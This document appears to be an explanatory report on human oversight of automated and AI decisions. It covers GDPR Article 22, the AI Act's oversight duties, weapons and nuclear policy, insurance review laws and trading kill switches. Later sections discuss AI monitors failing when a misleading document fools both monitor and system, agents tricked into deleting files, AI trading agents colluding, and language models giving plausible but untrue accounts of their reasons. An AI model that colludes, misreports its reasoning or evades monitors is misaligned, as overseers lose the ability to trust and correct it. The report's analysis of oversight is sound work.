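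The argument from dignity applies even when the software is accurate. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, EU data protection law protects people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". On this view, the office owes the claimant a hearing from someone who understands what losing the rent money means and can act on it. An official who signs after four seconds with the file hasn't provided that hearing. But a tired or prejudiced official can also offend a claimant's dignity, and some claimants would prefer the software. EU law lets people waive the protection by explicit consent.

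Some decisions have no agreed correct answer against which to measure software's accuracy. An official may have to decide whether a mother who missed a deadline while her child was in hospital had a good excuse. A military commander must judge whether the civilian deaths expected from an attack would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give their lives against the advantage of destroying it. Officials could set such weights beforehand for software to apply, which works for the cases they foresaw. Current AI models can also discuss a missed deadline at least as fluently as most officials. The case for having a person decide therefore rests more on authority than on ability, because a legislature gave the office, not its software supplier, the power to decide what counts as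 a good excuse.

The need for accountability also remains, because the 1% of claimants whom the software wrongs still need somebody to answer to them. That needn't be the official who signs. The head of the office, who chose the software and set its limits, is often a better candidate. Blaming the official who signed may only create another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

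Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The text calls this protection a right, but Helbing reads it as a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if the person has expressly consented, if a contract with the person makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, as EdLaw's *Automated individual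 decision-making* sets out. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Normally, a person must take part before a decision takes effect. Under the exceptions, the decision takes effect immediately, and a person reviews it only if the affected individual asks. For a claimant facing eviction, the timing of the review could matter more than its quality.

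Article 22 leaves open how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, but a Dutch case gives part of the answer. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how four Uber drivers went to court after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and Uber deactivated their accounts. For three of the four, the court found that Uber hadn't demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. That information and authority are close to the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs.

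Uber had to supply the proof, which mattered because drivers can't see what its review team does. In a related case, six drivers used their GDPR right of access to ask for their data and for information about how Uber's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride company, to hand over some of this information.

Companies might also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA could argue that it had only produced a number, and the bank could argue that its own staff had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision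 if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and banks generally don't know how the agency arrived at the score. The ruling puts duties on the agency because it has that information.

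It left the German court to settle three questions listed in MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*: whether the score played a determining role in this refusal, whether an exception to the prohibition applied, and whether SCHUFA met that exception's requirements. The first question will be hard to answer in other cases too. As with the police officers who used VioGén, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether loan officers follow the score blindly or study each file and conclude that the score is right. Planted errors could help a bank tell the difference.

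If a bank's loan officers nearly always follow an accurate credit score, Article 22 may apply. The bank might avoid this by having them depart from the score more often, but they would probably make worse lending decisions. A rule that protects people from machine decisions can therefore give a company a reason to have its staff disagree with an accurate machine. The bank can instead rely on one of the exceptions to Article 22, but only if it can show that the exception covers it.

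### Changes to the rule in the EU and the UK

The European Commission proposed to widen the contract exception in November 2025, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. At present, an organisation may find it hard to argue that automation was necessary if a person could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision.

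Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the proposal to the Uber case. They conclude that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a person could have made the decision. They also expect the package to let companies refuse more requests for personal data, for example when a worker is collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The two changes would reinforce each other, because drivers need that data to find out whether a reviewer did anything.

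The institute represents workers' interests, but its reading of the contract exception seems right. There is still a case for the proposal, because a person could in principle make almost any decision that software makes. If a human alternative always ruled out automation, the exception would cover almost nothing. A middle course would be to ask whether a person could decide in time and at a reasonable cost. This is often not possible for online fraud checks on small payments, but it usually is for a decision to end somebody's livelihood.

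EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text on the proposal from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, because it left Article 22 unchanged. A later working draft by the Council of the EU (2026) returned to Article 22 in May. It kept the form of a right, but an explanatory paragraph stated that an organisation isn't prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which Parliament and the Council can start negotiating. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies.

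The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has already gone further in allowing automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that took effect in early 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In practice, a person no longer has to make these decisions but must be available to review them if someone complains. Tighter limits remain mainly for sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a decision still counts as solely automated if an official merely clicks to approve it.

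### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (text reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The requirement applies even if a person makes every final decision.

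Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A company that sells software to the benefits office could add a button for overruling a recommendation and specify that an official must interview the claimant before using a low score.

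Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

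These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers of fast systems some flexibility. A provider might also argue that people are "enabled" to remain aware of automation bias if the login screen warns them about it, although warnings alone probably do little. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

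Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. The benefits office therefore can't give the job to a temporary worker who needs a manager's permission to overrule the software. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or rights.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, describes this as a standard of capability, meaning that a person must be able to override the system but need not be present at each decision. The European Commission took a similar position in its 2026 draft guidelines, under which a company can't take its system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who can't overturn the output. Bauer points out that outsiders see only the procedure, such as a training certificate or a name on a rota, which are poor evidence of capability.

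### The two-person check

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent and trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Each confirmation is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, so this part of Article 14 requires people in the loop.

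A second person can help greatly if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second officer knows that the first has agreed, or if the two faces are very alike, the figure could stay close to 10%. Requiring the officers to check separately limits their influence on each other but doesn't make lookalikes easier to tell apart. The second check also loses some correct matches. If each officer independently rejects 5% of them, the pair will lose nearly 10%.

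The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone being detained or deported. The exception makes some sense for live searches, because a second check can take minutes and a suspect may leave a railway station in that time. It makes much less sense when an officer is comparing a photograph with an archive and has time for a second check. For these later searches, Article 26 still forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

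### When both laws apply

Nannini and colleagues note that a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections can fall under both laws. If the agent sends rejections automatically while a trained recruiter watches and can withdraw any of them, that might satisfy Article 14. But nobody took part in deciding the rejections that the recruiter let through, so the employer would probably need an exception under Article 22. If the recruiter reads every application and decides, Article 22 no longer applies, but Article 14 still does because the agent's ranking may influence the recruiter.

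The automatic brake falls outside both, because it doesn't make decisions about people from their personal data and the EU regulates car safety mainly through its vehicle approval rules. Langer, Lazar and Baum name Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as other countries with rules on human involvement, though their requirements are less specific than the AI Act's.

### Weapons and human judgement

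The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, but the best-known phrase about human control comes from weapons policy. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, credit Article 36 with popularising "meaningful human control". Article 36 is a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons. It argued that it isn't enough for a person to press a button without knowing what the weapon will hit.

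The phrase caught on partly because it is vague, and some governments object to using it in law for the same reason. Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, describe a NATO research group's attempt to make the phrase more precise. The group identified six dimensions of control: the person's freedom of choice, ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree, so the dimensions are useful for comparing two weapons, but a treaty would still have to specify how much of each is enough.

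The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that the phrase doesn't require manual control of each shot. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then let the weapon select individual targets. Senior officials must also approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

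The UK takes a position in between, opposing weapons that work without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", as quoted by Boardman and McNeish. Since the involvement can come at any stage from design to use, the policy also allows a weapon to choose its own target under some conditions.

The ethical case for requiring a person draws on all four reasons. Nobody can reverse a death. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a machine with no sense of the value of life shouldn't have the power to decide who dies. The law of war also requires judgements of proportionality, and courts need someone to try for a war crime.

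Opponents of a ban reply that soldiers also kill civilians, whether out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, or by mistake. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that more autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, for example by making weapons more precise and by helping commanders see where civilians are. Constant human control would also need a radio link, which an enemy can jam. And few people think armies must give up artillery, although a shell has no sense of the value of life either.

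The comparison with artillery is less reassuring than it sounds, because the gunner chose where the shell would land, even if mistaken about who was there. A commander who sends out a weapon to search a large area for a week may not know where or what it will strike. Tight limits on area and time would give the commander control more like the gunner's, which is probably why they appeal to both sides.

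If an autonomous weapon reliably killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, requiring human approval would lead to more civilian deaths. Anyone who holds the dignity argument has to accept those deaths, and some people do. The other reasons for requiring approval would be much weaker, because a commander could still be accountable for launching the weapon. But tests on a range wouldn't show that a weapon was this much safer, since a real enemy will try to make it mistake a bus for a tank.

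Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing international rules. For now, the decision does not require any army to keep a person in control. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

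### Weapons that must fire within seconds

Missile defence is the hardest case for a strict requirement. As with the automatic brake, outside events set the deadline. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 67 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in about 22. An officer might have time to approve one shot, but not a separate shot at each of ten missiles arriving together.

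Boardman and McNeish mention such point-defence systems as a case where people may have to exercise control beforehand. A commander can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers, how fast an object must be moving before the system fires, and what should make it stop. With friendly aircraft nearby, the commander might leave the automatic mode off and accept more risk from missiles. These decisions can give the commander real control if he or she knows what is in the area. That control fails if the system encounters something nobody considered, such as a damaged friendly aircraft returning from an unexpected direction.

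The US directive doesn't require special senior approval for systems that a person supervises and that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden attack, if they select only objects such as missiles. This exception is fairly easy to justify because the systems cover a small area, work for a short time and don't select people as targets. But an incoming aircraft has a pilot, so a system that selects only objects can still kill people. The Patriot system's attacks on friendly forces show the harm the exception can allow.

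Having a person decide doesn't always prevent a mistaken attack. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, had several minutes and full authority to decide whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. They shot it down, but it was an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The crew were in a gun battle with small boats at the time and already expected an attack.

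### Nuclear weapons

The strongest agreement on human control concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over that decision. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024, Congress included in the annual US defence law a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

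The requirement that a person decide whether to use nuclear weapons depends least on AI's accuracy, because even a perfect machine would leave open who may start a nuclear war. The two governments also gave up little by accepting it, since neither had an obvious reason to hand the decision to software. The Lima statement set up no inspections and covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president could still act on a warning produced by AI, with perhaps ten minutes to decide and no independent way to check it.

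In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite system report five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. His reason for doubt came from outside the system, and a reviewer who saw only an AI system's confident summary might have no such reason.

### Health insurance in the United States

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. The insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and may refuse to pay. The patient may then go without it, so a refusal can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis.

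Long before AI, state laws usually required a doctor to sign such refusals, but a signature doesn't ensure a careful review. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described one example in their ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims where the diagnosis didn't match a list of accepted tests and procedures, and doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and wasn't AI, but simple matching software was enough to reduce the doctors' role to a formality.

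California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Any software an insurer uses to help must also take account of the individual patient and may not rely solely on group data. Regulators may inspect the software.

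The law lets the insurer approve treatment automatically. Treating approvals and refusals differently is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can harm patients' health. It also makes the requirement affordable. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a month and its software can approve 85,000. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each of the other 15,000, the work takes 2,500 hours, or about 21 doctors at 120 hours a month. Reviewing all the requests would take about 139 doctors.

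Other states have made similar rules. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", though they may use one for administrative support and fraud detection. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review any refusal based on medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's rule comes closest to addressing the problem at Cigna, because a doctor who approves a batch of refusals without reading them is relying on a recommendation.

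None of these laws sets a minimum review time. A doctor who sees the software's suggestion first may also give it too much weight while believing their judgement is independent. Requiring a licensed doctor does add some accountability, because the doctor could lose their licence. To enforce the rule, a regulator could ask insurers how long doctors spend on each refusal and look closely at anyone who averages a few seconds.

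State laws also miss many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and these cover most Americans who have insurance through work. Two patients with the same illness and the same doctor may therefore have different rights, depending on how their employers pay for care.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the person must be able to do | Main exceptions |
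|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a meaningful part in the decision, with the information and authority to change it | Explicit consent, necessity for a contract, or authorisation by law, with safeguards |
| UK rules since 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Step in afterwards if the affected person asks | Stricter limits for sensitive data |
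| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Abilities required only "as appropriate and proportionate"; military systems excluded |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A match from remote biometric identification | Confirm the match separately from a second person | Policing, migration, borders and asylum, where the law finds the check disproportionate |
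| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | No special senior approval for supervised local defence against objects |
| US-China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control of the decision | None stated, but not legally binding |
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | Decide after considering the patient's own circumstances | Approvals; self-funded employer plans |

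The rules that require a person to decide each case mostly concern decisions that can wait. A Californian insurer generally has days to answer a request, or 72 hours if it is urgent, so the legislature could require a doctor to decide without making treatment impossible. The US directive covers some weapons that can't wait for a person's decision, and for those it accepts human judgement exercised in advance. Biometric identification fits this pattern less well, because the exception for police and borders can also cover searches that aren't urgent.

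## Safeguards that replace direct human control

When a system acts too fast or too often for a person to approve each action, the people responsible for it need safeguards that partly replace direct human control. For example, a ship's commander sets the limits of an automatic missile defence and has to rely on them once it starts firing. Some safeguards block an action beforehand, such as a cap on how much a trading program may buy. Others can only find or repair mistakes afterwards.

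### Overrides, off switches and states of minimum risk

John McDermid, an engineer at the University of York, ranks the options by how directly people exercise control. In the most direct, a person can override the system. If nobody could do that in time, an automated off switch can shut the system down, as long as doing so causes no harm. His example is a stock-market system that suspends trading in a share when the share's value leaves a set range. Some systems would be dangerous if they stopped immediately, so they have to keep working until they reach a "minimum risk state", such as a car being stopped at the side of the road.

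McDermid argues that developers need stronger evidence before deployment as they move down this list, because people are relying on more of the machinery. For an override, the developer has to show that the person has the time, knowledge and skill to step in, and is likely to do so. An off switch has to detect trouble without a person's help in every situation the system may encounter, and the shutdown has to be safe. A system that must reach a minimum risk state also has to keep operating safely while part of it, possibly the AI, is broken.

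The risk that a backup system fails depends heavily on how long it is needed. Suppose a backup computer fails on average once in 1,000 hours of use. If a car needs it for 30 seconds to pull over, the chance that it fails in that time is about 1 in 120,000. If a ship needs the same computer for three days to reach port, the chance is about 7%. To make the ship's risk as small as the car's, the backup would have to average nearly 1,000 years of use between failures.

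A device that compares one number with a limit may be easier to test than a tired person's attention, so McDermid's order doesn't rank the arrangements by safety. He also points out that an override needs about as much assurance as an off switch if the person using it knows only what the system reports.

### Limits, monitors and stops

Operating limits are the conditions, ranges and permissions within which a system may act without human approval. Software checks each proposed action against the limits, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. For example, a benefits office could let its software approve claims of up to €1,000 a month but require an official to decide larger claims and all proposed refusals.

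For AI agents, Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing such permissions outside the AI model. An agent told not to delete files may still delete them if it misreads its task or somebody tricks it, unless its user account lacks permission to delete files. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, the systems and data it connects to, and the people it affects. Limits fail when this list is incomplete, and they can also fail when individually permitted steps add up to something harmful.

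A runtime monitor checks whether an input resembles the data on which the developers trained and tested the system. If it doesn't, the monitor can withhold the output and pass the case to a person. Suppose a hospital's head-scan tool reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 come from a new scanner that it handles badly. A monitor that flags 80% of the unfamiliar scans and 5% of the familiar ones sends 80 unfamiliar and 495 familiar scans to the radiologists, so only about one in seven flagged scans is unfamiliar. If the hospital makes the monitor less sensitive to save time, it will miss more scans from the new scanner. The monitor also doesn't detect the tool's errors on familiar-looking scans, because it measures only how unfamiliar a scan is.

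An automatic stop halts the tool when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example when the share of scans marked as bleeds doubles within an hour. If the threshold is too tight, the tool will keep stopping needlessly and the staff may disable the stop. If it is too loose, the tool will stop only after the harm has happened. A stop that uses the same faulty sensor or software as the system it protects may not work.

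When a system is stopped, it needs a safe fallback state. For the head-scan tool, this could be the old queue, in which radiologists read scans in order of arrival. Urgent patients would wait longer, and the queue is a safe fallback only if the hospital still has enough radiologists to keep up, which may not be the case if it cut staff because the tool saved time.

### Driverless cars that stop or ask for help

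When something fails, a driverless car often has a choice of places to stop. Braking in its lane is quickest, but another car may run into it. The hard shoulder is usually safer, but reaching it takes longer and requires working steering and sensors. The best choice depends on what has failed and where the car is, and the car has to make that choice despite the fault.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a minimum-risk manoeuvre can cause harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

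Some companies also use remote assistance, in which a person in an operations centre responds to a car's request for help or suggests a route while the car still does the driving. This differs from remote driving, where the person steers. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car would travel about 140 metres if an assistant took ten seconds to look at the camera images and respond. Remote assistance therefore works mainly for cars that have already slowed down or stopped safely by themselves.

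Remote assistance must also handle requests from many cars at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is about 8.3 hours of work every hour, which 12 assistants can handle with time to spare. If a problem affects the whole fleet and each car requests help ten times an hour, the assistants will receive 10,000 requests an hour and be able to answer only 1,440.

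During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and the company said they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars sent requests for human confirmation, and the spike in requests caused delays that added to the congestion. A company that staffs its operations centre for an average day will have too few people when requests surge.

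### The EU's rules for algorithmic trading

Financial regulators have combined most of these safeguards in one set of rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms whose computers decide details of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), written for national regulators by the EU's financial markets authority, ESMA, treats the regulation's main requirements as current law. ESMA also notes that the AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so these rules matter more for such trading than the Act's oversight duties.

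A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order. ESMA explains that the order is still algorithmic if a computer chose any of those details. This differs sensibly from Article 22 of the GDPR, which can cease to apply when a person is involved in the decision.

| When | What the firm must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from live trading, and set limits on orders, positions and the number of markets | 7, 8 |
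| Before each order | Automatically block prices outside a set range, unusually large orders and excessive numbers of messages | 15 |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Disable the system until a designated employee turns it back on | 15 |
| During trading | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event | 16 |
| In an emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | 12 |
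| After trades | Keep checking exposure, and compare the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers | 17 |
| Every year | Assess its own systems and compliance, and test them at twice the peak volumes of the past six months | 9, 10 |

The alerts alone wouldn't be enough. At the pace of Knight Capital's failure, a firm would accumulate about $12.5 million in unwanted positions in the five seconds before an alert appeared, and somebody would still have to read it. The automatic blocks can stop an order before it leaves the firm. They have to check the combined value of orders as well as the value of each one, because 10,000 orders of $50,000 would each pass a $100,000 limit but total $500 million. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the total when an algorithm splits a large order into pieces, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

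The emergency function, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", cancels only unfilled orders. Completed trades stand, so a firm that has shut down its algorithm may still own shares that are losing value. The regulation therefore also requires plans for managing the remaining orders and positions, and for shutting down without causing disorderly trading. In McDermid's terms, a trading firm needs both an off switch and a way to reach a state of minimum risk.

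Under these rules, both the trader in charge and a risk control function independent of the trader must still monitor the algorithm. Compliance staff must always be able to reach somebody with access to the kill functionality. The firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

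A trading error at the American bank Citigroup shows why it matters who can override a block. On 2 May 2022, a trader at its London arm meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, one of Britain's financial regulators, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

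The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains how the order got through. The trader received 711 alerts in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and 646 were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss without reading them all. No hard block applied to the order's total value. A hard limit of, say, $1 billion on that total would have stopped the entire order.

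ESMA now says that a block is not a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it. For soft blocks, it recommends that the trader have to take an active step to continue, such as retyping the order's details. This would probably have helped at Citigroup by giving the trader another chance to notice the wrong figure. The algorithm's slow pace did help. It was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, and it had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader stopped it.

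Firms also have to keep their limits up to date. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, especially in machine-learning systems that firms often retrain. It expects firms to count how often each control is triggered. A limit that never blocks anything may be far too loose, and traders learn to work around one that blocks orders all day.

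Each firm's controls mainly protect the market from that firm's own errors. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. This could happen even if every agent stayed within its own limits. If prices fell and many firms' automatic stops acted together, they could remove the remaining buyers and make the fall worse. The Bank has been exploring kill switches for such situations, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), but using one could cause the same problem if it stopped a large share of trading.

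### Finding and repairing errors afterwards

When a harmful action gets past the limits, people can sometimes still find and correct it, but they need a log to do so. A useful log for the benefits software would record what information the software had about the claimant, which version ran, what it decided and whether anyone intervened. Without a record of the version, an office that discovers a fault in one version can't tell which claimants to call. Trading firms must similarly record who changed their software, when, what they changed and who approved it.

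Manheim and Homewood point out that logs help only if someone can work out from them what happened. An AI model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence because, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a language model asked to explain a decision will produce a plausible answer that may not be true. The log should therefore include what the system did, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent.

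Reviewers can then check a random sample. Suppose they examine 3,000 decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* decisions is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

For 3,000 decisions, the chance of finding no errors falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. At any higher error rate, a sample this large would show at least one error more than 95% of the time. The office can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1%. When reviewers find no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.

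An error rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. To support a rate below one in a million, reviewers would need to check about three million cases and find no errors, so sampling is a poor way to show that a system almost never causes a disaster. For a group of 30 refugees among the 3,000 claimants, finding no errors would support only a rate below about 10%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, finding no errors among all 3,000 claimants supports a rate below about 0.17%.

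Once somebody has found an error, the organisation has to be able to reverse it. That gets harder as other people act on the mistake, but a short delay before an action takes effect can keep it reversible. An e-mail program that waits ten minutes before sending an agent's messages gives the user time to withdraw one, though it also makes replies slower.

An appeal needs a notice the claimant can understand, enough time to respond, and a person with the authority to change the result. It fails when people don't know that a machine has harmed them. If software misreads a job applicant's CV and ranks her 200th, she may never learn of the mistake. A benefits office can prevent much of the harm by continuing to pay the claimant while an appeal is pending.

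The steps in any such process multiply:

*share of failures repaired = coverage × detection × remediation*

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. Its review process covers 900 of them (90%), reviewers detect the error in 540 of those (60%), and the office repairs 270 of those in time to help (50%). Losses that seem tolerable at each stage compound, so the process corrects only 27% of the wrongful refusals, and the other 730 people get no help.

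The office gains most by improving the weakest step. Extending the review to every claim would raise the share of errors repaired in time from 27% to only 30%, while repairing 90% of detected errors in time would raise it to about 49%. Adding a second process with the same 27% success rate would raise the share to about 47% if the two processes caught errors independently, but would leave it at 27% if both caught the same errors.

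### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

An AI monitor can review every action of another system, which no affordable team of people could do, and it doesn't get bored. Such monitors are probably among the more useful substitutes for human reviewers of fast or high-volume systems, as Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests.

An automated monitor is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it monitors. For example, a document that misleads the system may also mislead the monitor. If a system errs in 1% of cases and the monitor misses a tenth of those errors, errors get through in 0.1% of cases. If the two learned from similar data, the monitor might miss 60% of the errors, letting them through in 0.6% of cases, even if it did well in tests on other kinds of error. People therefore still have to test the monitor, sample the cases it passes, and decide what happens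 when it raises an alarm.

### Anticipatory oversight

Numerical limits suit a trading algorithm better than an agent with broad duties. Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight for such agents, in which a person sets out the reasons and limits that should guide the agent before it acts, then revises them after seeing what it did. They call this written guidance a "normative agenda". For the AI secretary of a research-group head, its four kinds of content might look like this:

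- purposes: keep up with correspondence and protect time for research
- authorisation boundaries: book meetings freely, but never send an unpublished manuscript to anyone outside the group
- considerations: supervising students is a central part of the job, and matters more than publicity
- escalation triggers: ask before answering a complaint, or when the agent isn't sure who is writing

The considerations are the main difference from ordinary operating limits. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the secretary turns down a disproportionate number of students over a week because they tend to ask for meetings at short notice, which conflicts with the head's commitment to her students. An agent that knew why supervising students mattered might notice this conflict itself. Otherwise, the head could find the pattern in the log and change the agenda.

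They want the agenda to contain reasons rather than rules, because rules have exceptions that nobody could fully list in advance. For example, the secretary may normally decline requests from journalists, but perhaps not when the journalist is also an old collaborator. To make the agent follow the agenda, they would train it to respond to these reasons, build restrictions into its decision process, and add outside barriers, such as software that blocks certain recipients.

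This can go wrong if the head writes a poor agenda, the system cannot represent it properly, the agent does not follow it, or nobody reads the logs. Baum and colleagues hold the head responsible for a poor agenda or careless inspection, and the provider for the technical failures. They think that even if the head did everything right, she owes the neglected students an explanation, though not necessarily an admission of fault.

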